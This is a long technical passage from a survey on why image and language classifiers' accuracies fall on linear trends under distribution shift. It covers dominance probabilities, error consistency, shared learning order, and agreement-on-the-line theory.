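Among the 2,145 pairs of models, every dominance probability is below 0.09, and most are below 0.05. These low values are evidence of shared errors only for models of similar accuracy. If their errors were independent, two models with 75% accuracy would have a dominance probability of 0.19. The observed values for models of similar accuracy are at most about half of what independence would give. But a model with 21% accuracy and one with 83% would have a dominance probability of only 0.21 × 0.17 = 0.036 even if their errors were independent. The dominance probabilities fall as the difference in accuracy grows, and some of this fall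 would occur with independent errors too.

These counts leave out one classifier based on Fisher vectors, an older way of summarising an image. Including it adds 12,870 patterns, 666 of them outside the wedge. Most of these 666 are near the origin, but 195 form three clusters far from the diagonal. Mania and Sra could not explain why these probabilities change so much between the two test sets. The model's dominance probabilities are not unusual, and it still falls close to the same line as the others. Closeness is therefore evidently not necessary for a line, even if it helps to guarantee one.

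### Models that are only roughly ordered

Real models have dominance probabilities above zero, so Proposition 1 doesn't strictly apply to them. The four patterns that had zero probability under D now have small probabilities, and their signs in the residual create many separate cases, so Mania and Sra searched for the largest residual numerically. They set p₂₃ and p₃ to 0.1, which makes the gaps in accuracy about 0.1, allowed dominance probabilities up to 0.05, and tried a grid of values for the other probabilities. The next table compares their results with Proposition 1 for gaps of exactly 0.1.

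| Wedge | Patterns inside | Bound, ordered models | Largest residual, dominance up to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ₁ = 0.31, δ₂ = 0.38, ν₁ = 0.005, ν₂ = 0.008 | 100% | 0.055 | 0.083 |
| δ₁ = 0, δ₂ = 0.25, ν₁ = ν₂ = 0.005 | 95% | 0.025 | 0.045 |

These are distances from the line through the two outer models. Moving that line halfway towards the middle model halves the largest residual, so the figures in the last column become about 0.042 and 0.0225.

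The numerical result covers only one spacing of the three models, and some pairs of ImageNet models have dominance probabilities above 0.05. The result is most useful for showing how fast the guarantee weakens. The possible residual grows by two to three points when the weaker model is allowed to be right, and the stronger one wrong, on 5% of all examples.

### The harder case of CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10 and its reproduced test set, Mania and Sra used 30 models. The errors overlap at least as much as on ImageNet, with every dominance probability below 0.08 and most at or below 0.04. The wedge, however, needs δ₁ = 0, δ₂ = 1.7, ν₁ = 0.005 and ν₂ = 0.02. For ordered models with accuracies of 85%, 90% and 95%, Proposition 1 then allows a residual of

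1.7 × 0.025 + 0.02 + 1.5 × 0.02 = 0.0925

This is over nine points for models that differ by ten points. The CIFAR-10 classifiers tabulated earlier, by comparison, are all within two points of the raw line.

Mania and Sra reply that only patterns with a probability of at most 0.03 under D need such a large δ₂. Tripling a probability of 0.01 adds just 0.02. For patterns with a probability of at least 0.03, a wedge with δ₂ = 0.8 and ν₂ = 0.01 is enough in over 95% of cases. Using the narrower wedge for p₂₃ and p₃ in the example lowers the bound from 9.25 to 6 points, which is still loose.

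Sampling error makes the closeness values look worse than they are. The new test set has 2,000 images, so the estimate for a pattern with a probability of 0.03 has a standard error of about 0.004. The wedge must contain the most extreme of 24,360 such estimates, which may be off by several standard errors, and that would account for much of ν₂ = 0.02.

The CIFAR-10 line is too steep for the wedge, but its steepness doesn't undermine the argument itself. If every pattern that separates ordered models became exactly 1.7 times as common, the points would lie on an exact line with slope 1.7. The proof depends on the sum δ₁ + δ₂, the difference between the steepest and shallowest slopes the wedge permits, so it would work just as well for a wedge centred on a slope of 1.7. But even that wedge couldn't be very narrow for CIFAR-10, because the raw slope of the fitted probit line ranges from about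 1.5 to 2.4 over the tested classifiers.

### How much the account predicts in advance

We can measure dominance probabilities on the original test set before anybody collects shifted data. But measuring closeness requires labeled shifted data, because to find q for a pattern we need to know which shifted examples each model gets right. Anyone who has that data can measure the shifted accuracies directly and doesn't need a bound on them.

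For ordered models, closeness also nearly restates the result. When ν₁ and ν₂ are zero, it means that the slope between any two models on the plot is between 1 − δ₁ and 1 + δ₂, and a plot whose slope varies little is nearly straight by definition. The account explains how overlapping errors turn a large collection of classifiers into something like a single sequence, in which each better model adds examples to those that the previous one gets right. It leaves open why the shift should change the frequency of the added examples by a similar factor all along the sequence.

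Baek and colleagues, in their theoretical paper, summarise the account as an assumption that models learn in such a way that stronger ones don't fail where weaker ones succeed. This summary leaves out closeness, and some known exceptions to the trend show why closeness matters. Take two Camelyon17 networks that both have 95% ID accuracy, one with 95% accuracy at the new hospital and the other with 50%. Their dominance probability on ID data cannot exceed 0.05, because neither is wrong more often than that, so they meet the dominance condition as well as most ImageNet pairs do. At the new hospital, however, the first must be right and the second wrong on at least 45% of images.

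Other failures of closeness bend or reverse the trend. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that one ResNet-50 misclassified, so every pattern in which that network is right has probability zero there, and δ₁ must be close to 1. The trend on ImageNet-A bends sharply at about that network's accuracy. On CIFAR-10-Neg, better networks score about 20 points lower than weaker ones, so the weaker networks must be right and the better ones wrong on at least that share of the images.

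In each of these cases, we have to look at the shifted results to learn that closeness fails. Miller and colleagues point out that the condition had been checked only on reproduced test sets, where it is already plausible because the original procedure was carefully copied. They leave open whether we can use the condition to predict which shifts give linear trends, or which transformation of the axes gives the most precise ones. Mania and Sra also don't know when to expect their conditions to hold, or whether models resemble one another because of the data or because of the model classes people use.

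### How a model can leave the line

The bound is weaker for a model that is more accurate than all the others, because the line must be extrapolated to reach it. With accuracies of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, extending the line through the first two models to the third doubles the possible residual from 5.5 to 11 points. A new best model could therefore be well above the trend without violating either condition.

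Within the existing range of accuracies, a model can fall far from the trend only if one of the conditions fails. Mania and Sra conclude that a more robust model would have to get examples right that the other models get wrong, and that these examples would have to be more common after the shift. Suppose a new model and an ordinary one both have 75% ID accuracy, and each gets 15% of examples right that the other gets wrong. If the examples that only the new model gets right become 30% more common, and those that only the ordinary model gets right stay equally common, the new model will be 4.5 points more accurate after the shift. If each model got only 3% of examples right that the other got wrong, the same change would give the new model a lead of 0.9 points.

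Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, tested which condition fails for real models above the line. They pretrained one network on a much larger image collection, fine-tuned it on ImageNet, and examined it when its effective robustness was highest. At that point, its dominance probabilities when paired with ordinary ImageNet models were higher than those between ordinary models. By the end of fine-tuning, when most of the effective robustness was gone, they had returned to near the usual values. The tests found no clear failure of the closeness condition. Across all the groups of three models, 99.8% of the patterns were inside Mania and Sra's ImageNet wedge. Most of those groups contain only ordinary models, so the percentage is weak evidence about the unusual ones, but Andreassen and colleagues report that most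 patterns involving the robust models were also inside the wedge.

Andreassen and colleagues also looked at the 4.8% of ImageNet test images that every ordinary model got wrong. The network at its most robust classified 237 of them correctly, about a tenth. These images came from 198 classes, and the researchers found no feature common to them. They think low dominance probabilities mean that ordinary models share one scale of difficulty, while the robust models have a different one. The claim about ordinary models is too strong if it covers every image, because better networks do worse on some images, which is consistent with dominance probabilities of a few percent.

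A model can have a high dominance probability and still lie on the line. A version of CLIP adapted to ImageNet had almost no effective robustness in these tests, though its dominance probabilities were higher than those of the ordinary models. Unusual errors change shifted accuracy only if the shift makes the examples that only one model classifies correctly more common relative to those that only the other does. If both sets become more common by the same amount, the gains cancel.

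## Why separately trained classifiers make the same mistakes

Mania and Sra leave open whether classifiers share errors because of the training data, the type of model or something else. The answer affects which new models we should expect on the line. If the training data cause the overlap, a new architecture should preserve it, but a new dataset might not. If the cause is the way neural networks learn, a different learning method could remove it. The overlap could also come from the test photographs, since some may be too blurred or too badly labelled for any classifier to get right.

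### Correcting the overlap for accuracy

Two accurate classifiers are right together on most examples even if they have nothing in common. With accuracies a and b and independent errors, they are both right or both wrong with probability

expected = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

This is 82% for two classifiers with 90% accuracy and 50% for two with 50% accuracy. Error consistency, a measure first used to compare image classifiers with people, corrects for this:

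error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

It is 0 for independent errors and 1 for two classifiers that are right on exactly the same examples.

Suppose that two classifiers with 90% accuracy are both right or both wrong on 86% of examples, and two classifiers with 60% accuracy on 76%. Chance alone would produce an overlap of 82% for the first pair and 52% for the second. Error consistency, which corrects for chance, is therefore 0.22 for the first pair and 0.50 for the second, so the less accurate pair is more consistent despite its smaller raw overlap.

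Error consistency can be misleading when two classifiers differ in accuracy. Suppose one has 90% accuracy and the other 60%, and the better one is right wherever the weaker one is. The dominance probability is then zero, but their error consistency is only 0.29 because they must differ on 30% of examples. We should therefore compare error consistencies between pairs with similar gaps in accuracy.

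*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) sought to explain why years of reusing one test set had caused so little overfitting. It measured the raw overlap for the same 66 ImageNet models that Mania and Sra later used. The average overlap was 0.85, but would have been 0.62 if the models' errors were independent. Mania and Sra put the excess at about 0.25.

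Twenty networks chosen at random from an automated architecture search on CIFAR-10 had an average accuracy of 96.8% and an average overlap of 0.975. Independent errors would give an overlap of about 0.94. This excess is much smaller than for the ImageNet models because the CIFAR-10 networks make so few errors. But the error consistency calculated from these averages is about 0.6, the same as for the ImageNet models.

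A set of easy images that every classifier gets right would create some overlap by itself. Mania and colleagues consider a simplified model in which all classifiers are right on the easy images and make independent errors on the rest. This model matches an accuracy of 75.6% and an overlap of 0.85 if about 65% of the images are easy and each classifier gets 69% of the others wrong. The chance that all 66 classifiers fail on the same image would then be practically zero. In fact, they all fail on 4.7% of the images, so they share particular hard images as well as easy ones.

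### A common order of learning

Networks also seem to learn images in a similar order. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained 27 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet from different random starting points. After each pass through the data, they recorded the share of copies that classified each image correctly. Most of these shares were near 0 or 1 throughout training, and images moved from near 0 to near 1 as accuracy rose. If the copies had learned independently, most shares would have been close to the average accuracy.

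They then averaged each image's share over the whole of training, so that images learned early got high scores. The correlation of these scores was 0.99 between two separate groups of ResNet-50 networks, 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and the much weaker AlexNet. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could learn and then learned others, which is close to the ordered sequence that Mania and Sra assume. Networks trained on separate random parts of a training set also learned the images in a shared test set in nearly the same order, so the order depends less on the particular training examples than on the distribution they come from.

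Hacohen and colleagues found that networks learned examples in unrelated orders when trained to separate two largely overlapping Gaussian distributions in many dimensions, or to memorise photographs with randomly shuffled labels. Training neural networks by gradient descent therefore produces shared errors only when the data has suitable structure. However, a linear trend can exist without shared errors, as in the Gaussian model of Miller and colleagues.

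The learning method matters too. Hacohen and colleagues trained AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers, on CIFAR-10. The order in which it learned the examples had a correlation of only 0.35 with the order for neural networks, and this fell to 0.05 when AdaBoost used features from a pretrained network. They conclude that neither the data nor the learning method alone determines the order. This comparison is harder to interpret than the comparisons between networks. AdaBoost deliberately gives more weight to examples that its earlier classifiers got wrong, so it could learn examples in an unusual order even if its final errors were typical.

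### Changing one part of training at a time

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared a standard ResNet-50 with models that differed from it in increasingly many ways. Most comparisons used models with 74% to 78% ImageNet accuracy, which avoids most of the problems caused by unequal accuracies. For each pair, they reported the share of images that exactly one of the two models classified correctly. This share equals the accuracy gap plus twice the dominance probability, so we can calculate the last two columns below from their figures and the base model's accuracy of 76.5%.

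| Main difference from the base model | Second model | Accuracy | Only one model right | Error consistency | Dominance probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting point | ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 8.5% | 0.76 | 0.041 |
| Regularisation | ResNet-50 with dropout of 0.5 | 75.0% | 9.7% | 0.74 | 0.041 |
| Architecture | DenseNet-121 | 75.6% | 10.8% | 0.70 | 0.049 |
| Architecture | ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 74.6% | 14.7% | 0.60 | 0.064 |
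| Training objective | SimCLR | 75.6% | 12.8% | 0.65 | 0.059 |
| Pretraining on a larger ImageNet collection | ViT-S/16, a vision transformer | 77.9% | 12.5% | 0.65 | 0.056 |
| Pretraining on captioned images | CLIP-S, last layer fitted to ImageNet | 75.7% | 16.9% | 0.54 | 0.080 |
| Training on captioned images only | ALIGN, not fitted to ImageNet | 75.5% | 23.0% | 0.37 | 0.110 |

If their errors were independent, exactly one of two such models would be right on about 36% of images. When the models differ only in their random starting point, the figure is 8.5%, and changes in regularisation raise it only a little. Architecture has a larger effect, especially switching from a convolutional network to a transformer. The largest differences come from models trained on captioned images from the web. Kaplun and colleagues similarly found that on CIFAR-10, pretraining changed a network's predictions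 far more than its architecture did.

More data isn't enough to make a model's errors unusual. The transformer pretrained on a larger ImageNet collection makes errors closer to the base model's than the transformer trained only on the standard ImageNet data does. The comparison is rough because the two transformers also differ in size, but it suggests that how the images were collected and labelled matters more than how many there are.

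CLIP and ALIGN differ from the base model in their training objective and architecture as well as their data, so the table can't isolate the effect of the data. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues made a more informative comparison within one model, testing the larger CLIP-L both without ImageNet training and with a last layer fitted to ImageNet labels. Fitting this layer raised CLIP-L's accuracy from 76.6% to 85.0% and reduced the share of images that only the ResNet-50 got right from 10.7% to 3.9%. If the two models' errors were independent, that share would have fallen from 17.9% to 11.4%, so higher accuracy explains only part of the fall. Training on the same labels apparently makes errors more alike even when most of the network was not trained on ImageNet.

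The kind of difference between two classifiers matters as well as its size. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that CLIP-S was relatively more confident on classes of human-made objects, and ResNet-50 on classes from nature. They found no such pattern when only the architecture differed. A shift that changed the balance between these classes could therefore favour one of the two training sources, while differences between architectures would be more likely to cancel out.

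### Recent evidence from language models

The work on image classifiers is several years old, but the same question has returned for language models, partly because developers now use some models to grade or train others. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that error consistency ignores which wrong answer a model gives. They propose a measure called CAPA for multiple-choice questions. Let p₁(o) and p₂(o) be the probabilities that two models assign to option o. The observed agreement is the average over questions of

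Σ p₁(o) · p₂(o)

where the sum runs over the options. If every question has m options, and the models assign average probabilities P₁ and P₂ to the correct one, the agreement expected by chance is

P₁P₂ + (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) / (m − 1)

CAPA then applies the same correction as error consistency, (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

However, a model's accuracy, and therefore its position on a scatter plot, does not depend on which wrong answer it chooses. Suppose that two models always give one answer with certainty, each has 60% accuracy on four-option questions, and both are wrong on the same 30% of questions. Their error consistency is 0.58. Their CAPA is 0.32 if they choose among the wrong answers at random, and 0.66 if they always choose the same wrong answer as each other. A high CAPA can therefore overstate how often models are wrong on the same questions, which is the similarity that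 matters for the linear trend.

Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for 130 language models on two collections of difficult questions. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. Average similarity rose strongly with accuracy. They report consistent trends with other similarity measures, so shared wrong answers are probably not the whole explanation. In a preliminary look at causes, they found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Switching from the usual transformer architecture to Mamba did not seem enough to make errors more diverse.

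*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer on questions they both get wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

This measure does not show whether the models fail on the same questions. Two models could fail independently of each other and still agree on every shared mistake, if each question had one wrong answer that both chose whenever they failed. The measure therefore provides weaker evidence than Goel and colleagues' results for the kind of overlap that Mania and Sra's explanation requires.

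Kim and colleagues also found more agreement between more accurate models. On Helm, their regression predicts 74% agreement for two models from different companies if both are one standard deviation above average in accuracy, and 52% if both are one standard deviation below. A shared developer adds only 2 percentage points. On HuggingFace, a shared developer adds about 7 points and a shared base architecture about 8, more than the difference between accurate and inaccurate pairs there. Some of these models may not have been trained independently. Two Helm models from different companies gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

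Wrong answer keys could also make similarity rise with accuracy. Suppose that 4% of questions have a wrong key, that every model is marked wrong on these, and that models make independent errors on the rest. Error consistency is then 0.06 for two models that are right on 60% of the correctly keyed questions and 0.43 for two that are right on 95% of them, because wrong keys cause almost half of the more accurate pair's apparent errors. This effect is probably smaller in Goel and colleagues' data, since they chose questions on which the best models were still well short of perfect. Both studies date from the first half of 2025, so they don't show whether the increase continued in later models, and neither tested whether the models' accuracies follow a line under distribution shift.

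For images, Xu and colleagues found that vision-language models made the most consistently human-like errors across mild and strong distortions. This again suggests that errors depend on the data a system learned from, although these models also differ from ordinary classifiers in their training objective.

### Which new models should stay on the line

Errors caused by the examples themselves should persist in almost any new model, including one trained on different data. This probably explains some of the images that every ImageNet model gets wrong. The robust network that Andreassen and colleagues tested was trained on a much larger image collection, but it still misclassified about nine tenths of the images that every ordinary model got wrong. These shared errors limit how much any model can differ from the others, but they don't determine the order in which models learn the remaining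 images.

Most of the evidence on those remaining images suggests that neural networks are similar mainly because of the training distribution and its labels. If so, the trend should hold across new random seeds, optimisers, training subsets and most new architectures, as Miller and colleagues observed. There is less reason to expect it to hold when the training data come from a different source. Suppose a shift makes the images that only the new model gets right 30% more common and leaves the frequency of those that only the base model gets right unchanged. If the new and base models start with equal accuracy and the dominance probabilities are those in the table, a retrained ResNet-50 would gain a lead of about 1.2 percentage points over the base model, while ALIGN would gain 3.3.

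AdaBoost's learning order suggests that part of the similarity between networks depends on how neural networks learn, and that part would not extend to other kinds of classifier. Yet nearest neighbours and kernel machines fall on the same CIFAR-10.2 line as deep networks. Either their errors overlap with those of networks more than AdaBoost's learning order would suggest, or the shift has about the same effect on the errors that differ. Measuring dominance probabilities between these classifiers and deep networks would help to decide between the two explanations.

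The language-model results suggest that models' errors may become more alike as the models improve, even when they come from different developers. If greater ability causes this, future models should follow a common trend more closely. If the cause is that developers train on much the same text and on the outputs of one another's models, a capable model trained on different material could still fall off the line. Goel and colleagues note that establishing the cause would require a way to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable, which remains an open problem.

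## Agreement between models as a second line

Classifiers that share mistakes also tend to give the same answers. The agreement of two classifiers is the share of inputs on which they give the same prediction, right or wrong, so we can measure it without knowing the correct answers. In 2022, Baek and colleagues plotted the agreement of pairs of neural networks on shifted inputs against the same pairs' agreement on in-distribution (ID) inputs, using probit axes. Wherever the networks' accuracies were close to a line, their agreements were too, and the two lines nearly coincided.

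| Shifted test set | Slope, accuracy | Slope, agreement | Intercept, accuracy | Intercept, agreement | R², agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | 0.857 | −0.216 | −0.205 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | 0.839 | −0.287 | −0.226 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.834 | 0.870 | −0.228 | −0.239 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 0.762 | 0.766 | −0.289 | −0.266 | 0.974 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.946 | 0.972 | −0.309 | −0.274 | 0.993 |
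| FMoW satellite images | 0.952 | 0.954 | −0.163 | −0.121 | 0.995 |
| iWildCam | 0.700 | 0.411 | −0.037 | −0.094 | 0.424 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.046 | 0.075 | 0.226 |

In the first six rows, the slopes differ by less than 0.04 except on CIFAR-10.2. Baek and colleagues refitted both lines to 1,000 random subsets of ten models, and CIFAR-10.2 was the only one of the six where the 95% interval for the difference in slope excluded zero. These intervals are fairly wide (−0.07 to 0.06 for ImageNet-V2), so the test can't show that the slopes are equal. On iWildCam and Camelyon17, both the accuracies and the agreements scatter.

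Since agreement requires no labels, we can fit its line using unlabelled shifted inputs, then use the slope and intercept to estimate a network's shifted accuracy from its ID accuracy. On the shifts where both lines fitted closely, the average error of these estimates was between 0.5 and 3.9 percentage points.

The second line needs its own explanation, because accuracy does not determine agreement. Two classifiers with 90% accuracy could agree on as few as 80% of inputs or on all of them. The difficulty model and the shared-error argument only concern whether answers are right, so they don't determine how often two networks predict the same class when both are wrong.

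Earlier work had found that copies of one network, trained from different random starting points, agree about as often as they are right if they are calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches their accuracy. This doesn't explain the line, which also includes pairs with different architectures whose agreement rate differs from their accuracy. Agreement also seems to be informative without calibration. Yu and colleagues found that agreement ranked models by performance under shift with a correlation of 0.979 on RxRx1, a set of cell images, and 0.926 on ImageNet-R, although calibration was much worse on RxRx1.

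In the 2022 experiments on CIFAR-10 with fog, nearest neighbours, random forests, kernel machines and linear models shared the neural networks' accuracy line, but their agreement lines did not match it. Baek and colleagues concluded that the match was specific to neural networks, a view they revised in later theoretical work.

### Three kinds of disagreement in random-feature models

Lee and colleagues studied the question in random-feature regression, where predictions are real numbers. They defined disagreement as the average squared difference between two models' predictions and distinguished three cases by what the models have in common. They proved the following results for models of different widths that have no ridge penalty and more features than training examples.

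| What the two models share | Relation between ID and shifted disagreement | Intercept |
|---|---|---|
| Training sample, but not random features | Exact line | Zero |
| Neither | Exact line | Generally not zero |
| Random features, but not training sample | Not a line | |

Both lines have the same slope as the line for prediction error. To see why, recall that a model's error is the error F of an infinitely wide model plus a term that shrinks as width grows. Two models trained on the same sample with different random features scatter independently around the infinitely wide model. The average squared difference between two independent draws is twice their variance, so

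shared-sample disagreement = 2 · (error − F)

The same holds after the shift, with F* in place of F. The shift multiplies the width-dependent term by the slope. Shared-sample disagreement consists only of this term, so its line passes through the origin.

If the training samples also differ, the disagreement includes the variation due to the samples. This variation doesn't depend on width, so it changes the intercept but not the slope. Prediction error also includes the share of the target that the models fail to learn on average, which doesn't depend on width either. Both models miss this part in the same way, so it cancels in the difference between their predictions.

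For the hard shift worked through earlier, all three lines have a slope of 1.44, but the intercepts are 0 for shared-sample disagreement, 0.02 for independent disagreement and 0.11 for error. A model with an ID error of 0.256 has a shifted error of 0.479, whereas the shared-sample line would give 0.369. Disagreement here gives the slope of the error line but not its intercept.

When the models share their random features, the width-dependent part of the disagreement has two terms, and the shift multiplies them by different factors, so no single slope can describe the relation. None of the three kinds of disagreement gives a line when there are fewer features than training examples. With a small ridge penalty, the two exact lines become approximate.

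In the experiments of Lee and colleagues on real images, shared-sample disagreement followed a line on all three datasets, including Camelyon17, although the squared errors had no clear linear trend. Disagreement doesn't depend on labels, so changes in the rule linking inputs to labels don't affect it. Suppose a shift reverses every label in a two-class task and leaves the inputs unchanged. Each accuracy a becomes 1 − a, so the accuracy line has a slope of −1 on probit axes, while the agreements stay the same and their line has a slope of 1. Estimating shifted accuracy from agreement therefore requires some assumption about the labels.

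### Linear classifiers with a random part

In their later theoretical paper, Baek and colleagues returned to classification and to two Gaussian classes. They built each classifier from the best possible weight vector w*, scaled to length 1, and a random vector ε of length 1 perpendicular to it:

w = aw* + bε, with a² + b² = 1

With a = 0 the classifier guesses, and with a = 1 it is the best possible classifier. Intermediate values model a classifier whose training stops before it has removed the random initial weights. In simulations, logistic classifiers trained by gradient descent from random starting points showed the same trends in accuracy and agreement.

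With two classes, two classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong. Let z₁ and z₂ be the probits of their ID accuracies, and let ρ be the correlation between the noise in their two scores within a class. With spherical noise, ρ is the cosine of the angle between the weight vectors. Write Φ₂(z₁, z₂; ρ) for the probability that two standard normal variables with correlation ρ are below z₁ and z₂ respectively. Then

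agreement = Φ₂(z₁, z₂; ρ) + Φ₂(−z₁, −z₂; ρ)

The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second the chance that both are wrong.

A scale shift multiplies both accuracy probits by the same number m and leaves ρ unchanged, so the accuracies lie exactly on a line. But multiplying z₁ and z₂ by m does not in general multiply the probit of the agreement by m. The clearest example is two classifiers that guess, whose agreement is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π before and after the shift for any m. With ρ = 0.5, they agree on 66.7% of inputs on both distributions, whereas an agreement line with slope m = 0.6 would put their agreement after the shift at 60.2%.

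The next table applies the formula to two classifiers with 90% ID accuracy and spherical noise. As before, m = 0.6, so both classifiers' accuracy falls to 77.9% under the shift. The second column gives the ID accuracy that the best classifier w* must have for two such classifiers to have, on average, the ρ in that row.

| ρ | Accuracy of w* | ID agreement | Shifted agreement | Value on the accuracy line |
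|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% (limit) | 82.0% | 65.6% | 70.9% |
| 0.4 | 97.9% | 85.3% | 73.6% | 73.6% |
| 0.8 | 92.4% | 91.2% | 84.9% | 79.2% |

Agreement falls too far to match the accuracy line when the classifiers share no noise, and too little when they share most of it. Only the pair that shares an intermediate amount of noise is on the line.

The value of ρ that makes the two lines match depends on the size of the shift. Under a small shift, with m = 0.9, all three pairs are within 0.05 probit units of the line. As m approaches zero, both accuracies approach 50%, but agreement approaches 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π because the shared noise remains. So under a very large shift, the two lines can match only if ρ is close to zero. With m = 0.2, the middle pair would agree on 64.4% of the shifted inputs, rather than the 58.3% that would put it on the line.

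Baek and colleagues searched numerically for the values of ρ that keep an agreement within 0.05 probit units of the line, and summarised them as an interval around

0.3 · z₁z₂ · (√m − 0.2)

This is only a rough guide. For the pair in the table, their interval extends down to ρ = 0.12, where the exact formula gives a residual of about 0.11. A more complicated approximation in their appendix gives a best value of 0.39, very close to the exact one.

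The formula does explain why their classifiers often fall in the right range. With spherical noise, the average ρ is a₁a₂, which equals z₁z₂ divided by the square of the best classifier's probit, so it is also proportional to z₁z₂. If the best classifier is very accurate, a classifier with 90% accuracy can keep most of its random part, so two such classifiers have little noise in common. If the best accuracy is only 92.4%, two classifiers with 90% accuracy must both point nearly along w*, so they agree too often after the shift.

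The number of dimensions determines how far ρ can plausibly fall from this average. Two random vectors are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, as in Theorem 1 of Miller and colleagues. For the middle pair in the table, a bound in the theoretical paper puts ρ within 0.07 of its average in 500 dimensions, with 95% probability. In 20 dimensions the margin is 0.37, which is wide enough to cover nearly the whole range of the table.

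High dimension doesn't help if most of the noise lies in a few directions. In one simulation, the noise variance along the k-th of 500 directions was proportional to 1/k², so the first direction alone had 61% of the variance. Two classifiers' noise then depends mainly on how they weight a handful of directions, and ρ varied widely between pairs with similar accuracies. The agreements therefore scatter, even though the accuracies still lie exactly on a line because the shift only changes the scale.

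### When accuracy leaves the line

For agreement to serve as a check, it must also leave the line when accuracy does. Baek and colleagues split the agreement residual of a pair into a part that a pure scale shift would already produce, a part due to the two accuracy residuals, and a part due to any change in ρ. Their Theorem 5.1 concerns the part due to the accuracy residuals. Let z be the ID probit of the classifier that falls furthest below the accuracy line, δ its residual, and z* the ID probit of the best classifier. If the worst classifier remains better than guessing after the shift, some pair has an agreement residual whose second part is at least

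(2Φ(m√(z*² − z²)) − 1) · |δ|

The proof pairs the worst classifier with the best one. The best classifier's predictions nearly match the true labels, so agreement with it is nearly the same as accuracy. For z* = 2, z = 1 and m = 0.8, the coefficient of |δ| is 0.83, so an accuracy residual of −0.5 contributes at least 0.42 to the agreement residual.

In their published abstract, Baek and colleagues describe this as a lower bound on the agreement residual itself. That is stronger than the theorem, because the other two parts could have the opposite sign and cancel some of it. The result also assumes that the classes keep their labels and that the best classifier is among those tested, so it doesn't rule out the reversed labels described above.

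### Tests on pretrained networks

Baek and colleagues also measured agreement between the linear CLIP classifiers described earlier on CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of corruption. In each of the cases below, accuracy under shift was close to a linear function of in-distribution accuracy, but agreement was as close to linear only under fog, contrast and motion blur.

| Corruption | R², accuracy | R², agreement |
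|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Shot noise | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Glass blur | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Speckle noise | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Impulse noise | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| JPEG compression | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Fog, contrast or motion blur | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The first six corruptions had the largest gaps between the two R² values. On these, the variance of the representations within each class was concentrated in fewer directions than on the other corruptions, as the theory predicts. But the weakest agreement trends also came with the largest shifts, so the test can't separate the effect of concentrated variance from that of shift size. These corruptions also aren't the pure scale shifts that the theory analyses. A weak agreement trend under such corruptions would be a false alarm, since accuracy remains fairly predictable.

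In *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, Saxena, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained groups of classifiers from a single pretrained model and varied one source of randomness at a time. When each classifier started from a different random last layer, the agreement line matched the accuracy line. When they changed only the order of the training data, or trained each classifier on a different random 10% of it, agreement fell much less under the shift and its line was closer to the diagonal. For linear classifiers on CLIP representations, accuracy estimates on corrupted CIFAR-10 images had an average relative error of 15% with random last layers, 37% with different data orders and 36% with different subsets.

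This fits both theories. In the Gaussian model, two equally accurate classifiers that keep the same random vector have ρ = 1, so the shift can't reduce their agreement. In random-feature regression, models with different random weights produce a line with the right slope, but models that differ only in their training samples do not.

Networks trained from scratch are less sensitive to the source of randomness. In the 2022 experiments, even pairs of checkpoints from a single training run gave an agreement line that matched the accuracy line. The linear theory does not predict this, since the checkpoints share a starting point. Saxena and colleagues suggest that long training moves networks much further apart than light fine-tuning does. The theory may also explain why the two lines did not match for ordinary linear models in the 2022 experiments. Ridge regression, for example, has only one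 solution for a given training set and penalty, so a random starting point cannot make two such models differ.

### Similar weights and similar errors

Mania and Sra argue that overlapping errors, measured by a low dominance probability, help guarantee an accuracy line. This can be consistent with the need for a fairly low ρ because ρ measures shared noise in the scores, before the classifiers turn them into answers. Dominance probability is calculated from the answers, so it also depends on how often the classifiers are wrong. The next table applies the agreement formula to pairs with equal accuracy.

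| Accuracy of both | ρ | Dominance probability | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.8 | 0.089 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.090 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.4 | 0.073 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.044 | 0.51 |
| 97.7% | 0 | 0.022 | 0 |

The pair with 97.7% accuracy has perpendicular weight vectors and independent errors, yet its dominance probability is a quarter that of the 70% pair with ρ = 0.8. A highly accurate classifier is rarely wrong, so it can't often be wrong where another is right, however different their weights are.

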